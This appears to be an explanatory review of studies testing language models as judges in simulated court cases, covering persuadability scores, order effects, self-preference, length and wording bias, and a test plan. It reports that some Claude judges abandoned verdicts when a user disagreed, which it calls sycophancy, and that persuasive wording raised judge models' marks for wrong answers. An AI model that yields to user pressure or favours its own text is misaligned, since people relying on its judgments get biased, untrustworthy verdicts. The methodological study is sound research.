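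A judge that ignores the advocates will still score slightly above zero, because the formula counts every difference as positive. With about 100 trials for each pair, chance alone produces an average difference of about eight wins, which gives a score of 8 / 200 = 0.04. An average score has to be well above 0.04 before it is evidence of persuasion.

### How often the stronger advocate won

The population scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, which means the more successful advocate in each pair won 58 to 70 per cent of the time on average (the paper's text gives the upper figure as 71). The highest pairwise scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.41, equivalent to win rates of 63 to 91 per cent. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest score on both measures. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with reasoning had the highest population score, and DeepSeek-chat had the highest score for a single pair.

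All of these results were statistically significant, so the advocate made a difference to every judge tested. However, the significance tests assume that the trials are independent, and the trials reuse 15 cases and a limited stock of arguments. The results are therefore stronger evidence about these 15 cases than about hard cases in general.

Earlier research had found that larger models and models that reason before answering are harder to persuade, but the evidence here was mixed. In most comparisons within the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, the larger model scored lower, but Qwen3-8B scored lower than the larger Qwen3-32B. More reasoning was associated with lower scores for most of the large commercial models and higher scores for several of the others, though only one of these differences was significant.

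Legal Futures headlined its news report on the study *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges “too persuadable”*, a judgment that Suttle and Lillis avoid in the paper. They do not think any particular score is correct, and they call the question of how much persuadability is excessive a political one. Suttle told Legal Futures that the more persuadable a decision-maker is, the greater the advantage to those who can pay for the best advocates. This is also true of human judges, but nobody has a comparable figure for them. As Suttle notes, getting one would mean experimenting on judges. Without that figure, the results cannot show whether AI judges would reduce or worsen this inequality. The researchers recommend that anyone evaluating an AI tool for legal decisions measure and disclose its persuadability.

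### Why a random judge looks independent

Every advocate wins about half of its trials whether the judge forms a firm view of each case and ignores the advocates or tosses a coin. Both kinds of judge score about 0.04. Suttle and Lillis acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish them, although the first may be excellent and the second is useless.

On persuadability alone, GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning looks like the most independent judge in the study. Its average score was 0.089 when the advocates had only the facts and 0.080 when they had also seen the real arguments.

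If GPT-5-nano's verdicts reflected its own leaning in each case, they should have favoured the same party whoever argued. But they showed a statistically significant preference for one party in only eight of the 15 cases with the first kind of argument, and in six with the second. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its larger reasoning budget, the figures were 13 and 12.

This comparison is only suggestive. There were about 40 trials for each case, and a judge had to side with the same party in about 27 of them for the preference to count as significant, so the test would miss many mild preferences. The paper is also inconsistent about the order of presentation. It was random according to the method section, but according to the results section, the party that won the real case always came first. If the results section is right, an apparent preference for one party may be an effect of presentation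 order. The persuadability scores are unaffected either way, because each advocate argued for both parties.

### Swapping the order

An order-swap test repeats a trial with the same facts and arguments but reverses the order of the parties. The order has no legal significance, so the verdict should stay the same. Suttle and Lillis ran this test on the 116 trials between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o. These two advocates differed most in strength, so order should have mattered least in their trials. By then Google had withdrawn Gemini 3 Pro, so the researchers used Gemini 3.1 Pro instead and ran it in both orders.

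Swapping the order reversed GPT-5-nano's verdict in 58 per cent of trials. A judge that tossed a coin would reverse its verdict about half the time, and with 116 trials, 58 per cent is within the range of chance. Across all 20 judges, the share of reversed verdicts ranged from 11 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 58 per cent for GPT-5-nano. It was 14 or 17 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 16 or 18 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, depending on the amount of reasoning.

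The published table shows a significant lean towards one position for seven judges, two towards the party presented first and five towards the party presented second. Mistral Small had the strongest lean, choosing the first party only 35 per cent of the time. GPT-5-nano's verdicts were unstable, even though it chose the first party 51 per cent of the time. Checking only for a consistent lean would have missed this instability.

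A judge model may change its answer even when nothing else has changed, so a reversed verdict is not necessarily an order effect. To estimate how often this happens, Suttle and Lillis had the judges decide the cases repeatedly without any arguments. GPT-5-nano gave its usual answer 72 per cent of the time, and most of the others at least 85 per cent. The researchers conclude that for almost all the judges, swapping the order changed verdicts substantially more than repetition did.

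That conclusion is too strong for some of the best judges. With its larger reasoning budget, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer 92 per cent of the time. Two runs disagree when only one gives the usual answer, which could happen in up to 2 × 0.92 × 0.08, or about 15 per cent, of cases. The order swap reversed only 11 per cent of its verdicts, so random variation may explain all of those reversals. Claude Sonnet 4.5, also with the larger budget, gave its usual answer 97 per cent of the time, so two runs could disagree in at most 6 per cent of cases. The swap reversed 18 per cent of its verdicts, so order probably did affect them. A better control would be to run every trial twice in the same order, with the arguments included.

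The order of presentation also affects judgments outside law. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), models judged pairs of answers on a general benchmark. Swapping the order of the answers reversed 32 per cent of verdicts by Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and 12 to 15 per cent of those by the stronger MiniMax models. Order also affected the human judges of debates in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), who picked the correct side 63 per cent of the time when it spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second.

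### One argument instead of two

To find out whether the judges with low scores were really hard to persuade, Suttle and Lillis also tested them with arguments from only one side. Each judge first decided a case from the facts and the legal question alone. It then received the same case in a fresh prompt, along with an argument by GPT-5.1 for the party it had ruled against.

GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning changed its verdict 82 per cent of the time after reading a single argument. Some of these changes would have happened anyway, but two of its runs without arguments would disagree in at most about 40 per cent of cases, so the argument clearly had a large effect. The best explanation for its overall results is that GPT-5-nano follows an argument when it reads only one, but cannot reliably tell which of two is stronger. Two other small models, Mistral Small and Magistral Small, also scored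 low in the two-sided setting and changed their verdicts easily in the one-sided setting.

The table compares eight of the judges. The persuadability scores come from trials in which the advocates had not seen the real legal arguments. The last column gives the results when the judge could also see its earlier answer.

| Judge model | Average persuadability | Highest for one pair | Reversed by order swap | Changed by one argument | Changed with earlier answer shown |
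|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, more reasoning* | 0.110 | 0.172 | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 0.108 | 0.224 | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 0.103 | 0.233 | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | 0.125 | 0.259 | 23% | 29% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 0.185 | 0.397 | 16% | 76% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, reasoning | 0.201 | 0.352 | 27% | 82% | 63% |
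| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.117 | 0.216 | 35% | 75% | 90% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 0.089 | 0.131 | 58% | 82% | 77% |

*Gemini 3.1 Pro in the last three columns.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-nano have similar persuadability scores, but a single argument changed 11 per cent of Claude's verdicts and 82 per cent of GPT-5-nano's. Suttle and Lillis infer that the large commercial models score low because they form their own view of the case. The one-sided results and the order swaps both fit this explanation. Size alone does not explain the low scores, since the larger Qwen3-32B changed its verdict 81 to 93 per cent of the time after one argument.

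A judge that follows the only argument it has heard is not necessarily making a mistake, since these cases have no agreed answer. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on multiple-choice questions with right answers. Whenever a model answered correctly, it was shown an argument for a wrong option. GPT-5.1 gave up the correct answer 23.4 per cent of the time, and the rates for the seven models ranged from 17.5 per cent for Qwen3.5-35B to 97.3 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. Each of those changes was an error, whereas a changed verdict in a split appeal shows only that the argument had an influence.

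### When the judge can see its earlier answer

Suttle and Lillis also ran the one-sided test as a conversation. The judge saw its original answer, followed by the argument for the other party as a reply from the user. The researchers expected a judge to keep an answer it could see it had already given.

GPT-5.1 behaved as expected. With low reasoning, it changed its verdict 19 per cent of the time after the argument alone and 6 per cent in the conversation. All four Claude set-ups did the opposite, changing their verdicts more often in the conversation. With more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 11 per cent after the argument alone to 55 per cent in the conversation. With less reasoning, it rose from 18 to 66 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate rose from 44 to 75 per cent with reasoning and from 29 to 88 per cent without it.

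Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user, which training for helpfulness can encourage. But the conversation changes two things at once, by letting the judge see its earlier answer and by adding a user who disagrees with it. Other studies suggest that the disagreement is the more likely cause.

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025), models answered questions about the latitude of cities and then received advice that supposedly came from another model. Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, changed its answer 13.1 per cent of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5 per cent when it could not. So showing a model its own answer can make it less likely to change that answer when the disagreement doesn't come from the user.

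In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) gave eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, moral dilemmas with no right answer. The models were generally more influenced by a position when the prompt presented it as their own earlier judgment. Nikeghbal and colleagues found that every model they tested gave up correct answers more often when the prompt attributed the opposing argument to the model itself. Both results suggest that models give extra weight to what they take to be their own views. That makes Claude's readiness to abandon its visible verdict harder to explain unless the user plays a part.

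*Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) gives more direct evidence that a user's objection matters. After a model answered a multiple-choice question, it either received a conflicting answer from another model, presented as a user's reply, or compared the two answers side by side. Seven of the eight models accepted the conflicting answer more often as a reply than in the comparison. GPT-4.1 accepted it 36.2 per cent of the time as a reply and 26.5 per cent in the comparison. GPT-4o-mini was the exception, at 37.6 per cent as a reply and 46.1 per cent in the comparison. The study supports the general explanation, but it included no Claude models, so it does not test the judges that showed the largest effect.

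A researcher could easily separate the two explanations by leaving Claude's earlier verdict in view and attributing the new argument to the losing party's lawyer instead of the user. If Claude then kept its verdict more often, the user's disagreement would be the main cause of its changed verdicts.

A two-sided trial has no single user whose opinion the model can agree with, and Suttle and Lillis think this largely removes the problem. It could return if a simulation asked the judge for a provisional verdict and then let one side respond. One-sided tests are therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave in a courtroom, and they can overstate or understate how easily it is persuaded. GPT-5-nano looks easily persuaded in one setting and immovable in the other, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 may look resistant or compliant depending on how the researcher words a one-sided test.

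### Legal content or style

A strong advocate can win through better legal points or better presentation, and the difference matters for fairness. A lawyer who draws the judge's attention to something important may improve the decision, but a verdict that depends on fluency is harder to defend.

Suttle and Lillis first compared arguments that the advocates wrote with and without seeing the real legal arguments. If these hints had helped the weak advocates catch up, the judges' persuadability scores should have fallen. With the hints, the average score was lower for 13 of the 20 judges, the same for one and higher for six. None of the differences was significant, so this comparison is at most weak evidence that content matters.

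In the next test, the same model wrote both arguments in each trial, one with the hints and one without. Four judges heard GPT-4o against itself and GPT-5.1 against itself, which gave eight contests. The side with the hints won more often in all eight. Its win rate averaged about 61 per cent for GPT-4o and 54 per cent for GPT-5.1, as one would expect if the weaker advocate had more to learn from the real arguments. Only one result was statistically significant on its own. With GPT-4o as the advocate and DeepSeek-chat as the judge, the side with the hints won 68 per cent of the time.

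Suttle and Lillis treat the eight wins as a result in itself, with a *p* value of 0.0039, the chance that eight coin tosses all come up heads. It doubles to 0.0078 if eight losses would have been equally noteworthy. More importantly, the calculation assumes that the eight contests were independent, and they probably weren't. The win rates fit about 97 trials for GPT-4o and 103 for GPT-5.1 before every judge, which suggests that all four judges ruled on the same pairs of arguments. If a few of the arguments written with hints happened to be very good, they would have won before all four judges.

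If the judges had always agreed, there would have been only two independent results, one for each advocate, and two wins out of two happen by chance a quarter of the time. The judges did not agree completely, so the evidence is stronger than that but weaker than the p-value of 0.0039 implies. A sounder analysis would measure how much the results vary from case to case. The test still supports a small advantage from better legal content, more convincingly for GPT-4o than for GPT-5.1.

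The researchers also compared countries, assuming that the models know more American law than Irish law and can therefore recognise a good American legal argument more easily. If the content of the arguments matters, the stronger advocates should have a bigger advantage in American cases. Persuadability was higher for the American cases than for the Irish ones in 34 of 40 comparisons (20 judges with two kinds of argument each). When the advocates had only the facts, the scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with more reasoning were 0.197 for the United States, 0.090 for England and Wales and 0.068 for Ireland.

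With only five cases from each country, a couple of unusual disputes could produce this pattern. Smaller samples also make chance differences larger, and with about 32 trials for each pair of advocates, a judge that ignored the advocates would score around 0.07. Claude's Irish score is therefore no evidence of persuasion. Differences among the three countries were significant in only 13 of the 40 comparisons, and Suttle and Lillis draw no strong conclusion from them.

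The judges responded differently to the number of points in a submission. Submissions with more separate points did better before the Qwen models, winning up to 59 per cent of the time against submissions with fewer, but won only 43 to 45 per cent of the time before Gemini 3 Pro. An advocate tuned to persuade one of these judges could therefore do worse before the other. The counts, made by Claude Sonnet 4.5, are rough. When two research assistants counted the points in 50 submissions, they agreed on the number for only one submission.

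Submissions that relied mainly on the text of the law did better overall than those that relied mainly on its purpose. GPT-5.1, the most successful advocate, made purpose its main argument in 36 per cent of submissions, compared with 55 to 66 per cent for the others. But an advocate may argue from a law's purpose because its wording favours the other side, so a weak case could explain both the choice of argument and the loss. Researchers would have to assign the type of argument at random to find out whether it affects the verdict.

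### What two law graduates preferred

Suttle and Lillis also asked two law graduates to compare 180 pairs of arguments. Each pair came from two advocates arguing the same side of the same case, and the graduates chose the argument more likely to persuade a judge.

The graduates agreed on only 100 of the 180 pairs. Two people choosing at random would agree on about 90. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.116. Either the arguments were too similar in quality to tell apart, or the graduates had different ideas of what persuades a judge.

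| Advocate | First graduate | Second graduate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 65.6% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.7% | 44.4% |
| GPT-4o | 44.4% | 48.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.3% | 47.8% |

The table shows how often each graduate preferred each advocate. Both graduates ranked GPT-5.1 first, as the judge models did. The judge models consistently ranked GPT-4o least persuasive, but the first graduate ranked Gemini 3 Pro lowest and the second ranked Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowest. Suttle and Lillis take this to mean that the judge models respond to some features of an argument that the graduates did not consider important.

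These figures are weak evidence for that claim, though it may be true. Each advocate appeared in only 90 pairs, so the margin of error is about ten percentage points. The second graduate's preferences were all close enough to 50 per cent that chance could explain them. The graduates also compared two arguments for the same party, whereas the judge models chose between opposing parties. In a closer comparison, experienced lawyers or judges would decide the same two-sided trials as the models, with enough of them ruling on each trial to show how much they disagree.

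## Testing the judge model for bias

A judge model is biased when something other than the merits of the case regularly affects its verdicts. Bias does the most damage to a study of persuasion when it favours one of the things being compared. For example, if one advocate always speaks last, a judge's preference for the last speaker can be mistaken for that advocate's skill. The same preference won't distort the comparison if each advocate speaks last half the time.

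### Self-preference

Suppose a GPT advocate beats a Claude advocate in 60 per cent of trials before a GPT judge. GPT may argue better, or the judge may favour text from its own model, a bias called self-preference. This bias can also distort results when one model plays every part, as in Siedler's trials. A "methodical" advocate probably writes more like the model does by default than a "folksy" one does, so the judge could favour the methodical advocate because its text is familiar.

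The best test compares how different judges treat the same text. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing which model wrote them. For each answer, the researchers took the average rank given by the other seven judges and subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it. If the others rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it first, the difference is three places.

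All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Counting how often each model preferred its own answer would have given different results. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4 per cent of its rivals, but the other judges also thought its answers were the best, so the gap was only 0.97 places. Qwen 3.5 122B preferred its own answer in 30.2 per cent of comparisons, yet ranked it 0.73 places higher than the others did.

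The effect appeared in the main test even though the authors' names were hidden, so hiding them is clearly not enough. Showing the names reduced the effect by only 0.09 places. The doctors' review of the answers is unfinished, so a model that ranks its own answer higher than the other models do is not necessarily wrong. It may value the same qualities when it writes and when it judges. For a courtroom study the reason hardly matters, because an advocate judged by its own model gains an advantage it would not have before another judge.

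A judge can also favour answers from its own family of models. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested four families of older models on pairs of answers, and no judge assessed its own text. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0 per cent of the available points, while the other three judges gave them 54.4 per cent, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. Yi's answers were weaker, but the difference was the same: the Yi judge gave them 49.7 per cent and the other judges gave them 42.1 per cent. Across the four families, the difference ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

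A more obvious method would compare how much a judge supports models from its own family with how much it supports models from other families. Because this comparison doesn't separate bias from the quality of the answers, it makes Qwen appear biased by 16 points and Yi not at all.

Familiarity may explain part of the effect. Text from a related model was easier for the judge to predict, and when Awuni and colleagues controlled for this, the statistical effect of model family fell by 61 per cent. But *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared equally predictable texts and still found self-preference on programming tasks, though hardly any on health questions.

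Many studies appear to have overstated self-preference. A judge that cannot answer a question may choose between two answers almost at random, and so will sometimes choose its own bad one. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by replacing the judge's own bad answer with an equally bad one from another model. In one test, Qwen 2.5 7B gave its own inferior answers an average 37.6 per cent chance of winning, only 4.9 percentage points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. Across the four earlier studies the paper repeated, uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6 per cent of the measured self-preference.

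The same substitution would work in a simulated trial, but someone has to establish that the two arguments are equally weak, which is difficult in a case with no agreed answer. Using judges unrelated to any advocate is easier. The prompt should also leave out which model wrote each argument. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found no self-preference in a blind test where models made selections instead of writing text. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, even when the label was false.

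### The advantage of the last word

In Siedler's trials the defence always replies to the prosecution. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested how much speaking order can matter. Four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) debated 145 questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. The judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku, and each side had three turns of about 200 words. Developers have since released much stronger models.

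The researchers ran the debates in two formats. In simultaneous debates, neither side saw the other's argument for the current round before writing its own, so the judge could read the same debate with either side first. In sequential debates, the second debater answered the first in every round and had the last word. Swapping the text would have put replies before the arguments they answered, so the researchers held each debate again with the other model opening.

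Each pair of models met in 290 sequential debates. If position made no difference, the second debater would win about 145 of them, and would win 163 or more only about 2 per cent of the time. In five of the six pairings, the second debater won significantly more than half. The exception was o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the most one-sided pairing, where o3 won 76 per cent of the debates.

This result comes from a single judge model, and other set-ups give different results. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found no significant difference between simultaneous and sequential debates. However, it measured how often the judge was right, which a mild preference for the last speaker would barely change because it would help right and wrong answers about equally. In *When Order Matters* (2026), models spoke in turn and then settled on a majority answer, and the first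 speaker had the most influence. Suttle and Lillis found some judges that favoured the earlier speaker and others that favoured the later one. Researchers therefore have to measure the effect for each judge and format.

If the defence always speaks last, a high acquittal rate cannot show that it argued better than the prosecution, because the judge may favour the last speaker. Comparing two defence teams is safer because both speak last, but it can still mislead. A "provocative" lawyer may be especially good at replies, and would then seem less persuasive when speaking first. Siedler's judge also reads summaries instead of the debate, which could weaken the effect of speaking last or make it depend on the order of the summaries.

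The simplest way to correct for bias from speaking order is to let the defence open in half the trials, or to use simultaneous rounds. But a researcher who wants to predict a real court's verdict should keep that court's order of speaking, because its decision-makers would hear the arguments in that order.

When the advocates write separately, an order-swap test can reveal this bias. If a judge favours one argument with probability *p* whatever the order, the swap reverses its verdict with probability

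2*p*(1 − *p*)

Ordinary inconsistency produces an expected reversal rate of at most 50 per cent, so it cannot explain a rate clearly above that. In Awuni and colleagues' study, the overall rate was 55.4 per cent. The Gemma judge's rate was 78.8 per cent, as one would expect if it picked the first answer about 88 per cent of the time.

Averaging the two orders cancels this bias, but it also turns each reversed pair into a tie, so Gemma's real preferences can show in only about a fifth of the pairs.

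### Advocates who argue what they believe

Carro and colleagues also asked whether a model argues better for a position it already holds. They asked the four debaters each of 300 questions five times, then reworded the questions. They kept the 145 questions on which every model gave the same answer after rewording.

Before a sequential debate, a debater model read a description of the judge as someone likely to disagree with its view, then chose which side to argue. Models chose to argue against their own view far more often with this description than without it. But the real judge never received this persona and had instructions to stay objective, so the experiment shows how debaters choose a side for an audience but doesn't show that the choice helped them win.

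The debaters were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed. Carro and colleagues measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, which rise more for a win against a higher-rated opponent. In simultaneous debates, o3 scored 110.7, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 12.9, GPT-4o scored −35.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored −88.3. The 199-point gap between o3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash means o3 would be expected to win 76 per cent of debates between them. When the researchers rated each model separately for arguing for and against its own view, all four scored higher when defending it.

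The judge's own opinion could explain this result. The judge chose the same side of a given question about 85 per cent of the time, regardless of which models were debating, and Carro and colleagues suggest that its prior beliefs substantially influenced its choices. Models trained on similar text probably share many moral views, so a debater arguing for its own belief was often arguing for the judge's as well.

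Another of their findings fits this explanation. Outside the debates, GPT-5-chat compared arguments that the same model had written for and against its own beliefs. It rated the arguments against those beliefs as clearer, more relevant and better supported. If the better arguments lost more often, something other than their quality was probably deciding the debates.

When a model that thinks John Doe acted in self-defence wins an acquittal, its belief may have helped it write a better defence, or the judge may already have been inclined to acquit. To tell these apart, the researcher needs to know the judge's view before it reads any arguments. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recorded each judge's answer and confidence before the debate in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Taking this first verdict in a separate run is safer, because a judge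 that can see its earlier answer may behave differently.

### Length

A methodical advocate will often write more than a folksy one, so a judge that rewards long submissions may seem to reward a methodical style. In Ansari and colleagues' study, an answer twice as long as another ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after adjusting for its author and position. In simulated consultations with patients, the difference was as high as 3.00 places. Longer answers may deserve some of this advantage, because they can contain more useful medical information.

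Length can also make a judge less accurate. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) compared models' rankings of arguments in online debates with the results of a formal scoring method. With simple instructions, the models did best on short arguments. Adding worked examples to the prompt reduced the problem.

A word limit does not rule out length bias, since one advocate may write 290 words under a limit of 300 and another 180. The researcher should match the actual lengths and check that this hasn't removed any legal point. The researcher can also pad the shorter submission with sentences that repeat its points. If it then wins more often, the judge is biased toward longer submissions.

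Matching can also remove a real advantage. If methodical advocates win because they explain the evidence in detail, cutting that detail will weaken their arguments, so the results are worth reporting both before and after matching.

### Confident and emotional wording

A charismatic advocate is supposed to use emotional language, so a finding that charisma wins before a particular judge may be correct. But it doesn't show that the charismatic side had the better case, or that people would react the same way. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Can You Trick the Grader?* that persuasive wording raised judge models' marks for wrong answers to mathematics problems, where wording should make no difference.

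*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* found that people are also swayed by how one side's arguments are presented. Changes to the presentation, including length and wording, moved the verdicts of 369 people towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points, across debates where that side was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The study used only altered debates that had swayed at least one of six models, so a typical change might have less effect. None of the four kinds of change had a significant effect on its own.

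Researchers can test for the effect of wording by having an unrelated model rewrite both sides' submissions in the same plain style. A person can then check that every fact and legal point remains. If one side's advantage disappears when the judge model rules on the rewritten submissions, it probably came from the wording.

A model judge can rank speeches as people do but score them differently. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) had 23 models rate 631 debate speeches, each of which had already been marked out of five by 15 people. The larger models generally ranked the speeches much as people did but gave lower marks. Qwen 2.5 72B gave speeches by human experts about 4, as people did, but it gave speeches by GPT-2, an early and weak language model, about 1.5, almost two points below the human average. A judge like this may exaggerate the gap between two advocates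 even when it ranks them correctly.

The best judge from each of five model families also rated speeches by GPT-4.1 above those by the human experts. These judges included Claude 3.7 and Llama 3.3, so a preference for their own text cannot fully explain the result. Nobody collected human ratings of the GPT-4.1 speeches, so it is unclear whether GPT-4.1 writes better speeches or the judges share a bias toward text by language models. The speeches also had no opponent, so the ratings are not evidence of who would win a trial.

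### Repeated questions and fixed rubrics

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found that language models can give unstable answers to identical legal questions. In a small experiment, this instability can make two equally good advocates look different. Rewording a question can have the same effect. Carro and colleagues had to drop 155 of their initial 300 questions because at least one model changed its answer when the wording changed.

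A judge model may be less consistent when the cases are close. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed models pairs of answers in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro was inconsistent on 7.2 per cent of pairs when the answers came from models of very different ability, and on 25.0 per cent when one model had written all the answers. For GPT-5-Chat the figures were 14.3 and 43.6 per cent, although the paper's abstract gives the rate for both models as nearly a quarter on difficult cases.

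Feng and colleagues suspected that the judge models were changing their standards from one pair to the next. They had the judge write a rubric, or list of marking criteria, once for each question and apply it to every pair of answers. This reduced inconsistent verdicts by 16.1 per cent, so a rate of 40 per cent would fall to about 34 per cent. It also reduced logical contradictions, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, by 11.0 per cent.

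In a simulated trial, the rubric would set out what the prosecution must prove and how strong the proof must be. The researcher should write it before the judge reads any arguments and use it in every trial of that case. A lawyer should check it, because a judge can apply a mistaken rubric consistently. But a rubric will not remove self-preference. Ansari and colleagues found an average self-preference of 1.26 places without their marking criteria, almost the same as with them.

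### Panels of judges

Combining the verdicts of several judge models can cancel some of their errors, but the benefit is modest. Feng and colleagues' panel of three strong models was inconsistent on 24.5 per cent of difficult pairs, compared with 25.0 per cent for its best member. A panel of weaker models reduced inconsistency more on the easy pairs, from 13.3 to 11.6 per cent.

The choice of judges on a panel can matter more than their number. Awuni and colleagues compared a panel of four judges, each from a different model family, to panels in which a judge shared a family with one of the competitors. Changing the members altered 18.5 per cent of outcomes. A courtroom panel should therefore exclude models from the advocates' families or include equal numbers from each.

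The judges should also vote separately. When Feng and colleagues had several copies of Qwen3-4B discuss their verdicts, inconsistency on difficult pairs rose from 38.6 to 65.1 per cent. Discussion improved a larger Qwen model's judgments on difficult pairs but worsened them on easy ones. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *On Bias Amplification and Resistance in Multi-Agent Based LLM-as-Judge* that debate among judges sharply amplified several biases, including position and length bias.

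Software can also introduce bias. In the debates between judges in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, the program counted any unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for answer A. It did not save the raw responses, so nobody could tell how often this happened. If A were the prosecution, these failures would look like a bias towards guilty verdicts. Saving every response and counting unreadable verdicts separately avoids the problem.

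### What a judge adds

These biases raise the question of whether a debate needs a judge at all. In *The Judge Effect in Two-Round Legal Debate on LegalBench*, Johnson, Bilgin and Licato (2026) compared debates with and without a judge on contract questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks with known answers. Adding a judge improved accuracy in all three set-ups, each of which used a single model throughout. They also report token use, which a judge increases by reading the arguments and writing a decision.

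In *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026), using a judge improved accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but the improvement was smaller on legal tasks and with stronger debaters. The judge was a strong model and small models gained most, so some of the improvement may have come from what the judge already knew. Higher accuracy may justify the cost of a judge, but the judge still needs to be tested for bias, because it can be right more often overall and still favour the last speaker in close cases.

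### A test plan for one experiment

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a charismatic defence wins more acquittals than a pedantic one. One model writes all the arguments, and a model from another family judges them. Each kind of defence argues each of 40 criminal cases five times, for a total of 400 debates. The prosecution always has the same plain instructions and speaks first. The charismatic defence wins 60 per cent of its trials and the pedantic defence 50 per cent.

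The researcher should calculate the difference for each case and average the 40 results, because five debates about the same case are not independent evidence. If the differences have a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error is about 2 × 25/√40, or 8 points. With an average difference of 10 points, the true difference is probably between 2 and 18 points, which looks like a real effect. Five further tests could show that it isn't, and the researcher should write down the stopping rules before running them.

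1. Swap the order. Hold 400 new debates in which the defence opens and the prosecution replies. If the charismatic lead disappears or reverses, the researcher should not claim that charisma helps in general. The lead may depend on having the last word.

2. Swap the judge. Give the original debates to three more judges, from different families and unrelated to the advocate model. If the lead disappears or reverses with any of them, the researcher should not make a claim about judge models in general, and should name the judges that showed the effect.

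3. Match the length. Hold another 400 debates in which the two defences write almost the same number of words. If the lead falls to 3 points with a margin of error of 8, the researcher can no longer claim an effect of charisma separate from length.

4. Rerun with new seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices a model makes as it writes. Hold 400 fresh debates with new seeds and analyse them separately from the first batch. If the new batch shows no clear lead, the claim should stop there. It should also stop if the charismatic defence's own win rate differs between the two batches by about as much as the two defences differ from each other.

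5. Run with no arguments. Have the judge decide each case record ten times without hearing either side. If most cases get almost the same verdict every time, with or without arguments, the researcher should not claim a general effect on verdicts, because any lead comes from the few cases that remain open. Then hold 200 debates with a plain defence. If it also wins 60 per cent of its trials, charisma has not helped, and the original difference arose because the pedantic style did worse.

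The plan takes 1,800 debates and 3,400 verdicts, including the original experiment. The runs without arguments are the cheapest and are worth doing first. They let the researcher find out, before paying for any debates, which cases are too one-sided to reveal much about persuasion.

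## Reworking the figures of a published study

In his paper on the Strategic Courtroom Framework, Siedler draws four main conclusions from more than 7,000 trials. Teams of advocates with different traits beat uniform teams, and three rounds of argument work best. The traits "quantitative" and "charismatic" help most. A small model trained to choose traits for the defence, called the orchestrator, beats the best fixed traits. The paper contains enough figures to check these conclusions with simple arithmetic, and most of the conclusions are weaker than they look.

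### How the ratings work

Siedler scores the traits with chess-style Elo ratings. Every trait starts at 1500, and a side's rating is the average of its traits' ratings. If the prosecution's average is *R*ₚ and the defence's is *R*_d, the defence's expected score is

*E*_d = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ₚ − *R*_d)/400))

This is the predicted chance that the defence wins. It is 0.5 when the sides have equal ratings, and a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. After the verdict, each trait's rating changes by

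*K*′(*S* − *E*)

where *E* is its side's expected score and *S* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. *K*′ controls the size of the change. Siedler sets it to 32 × (0.5 + *c*), where *c* is the judge's confidence, so it ranges from 16 to 48.

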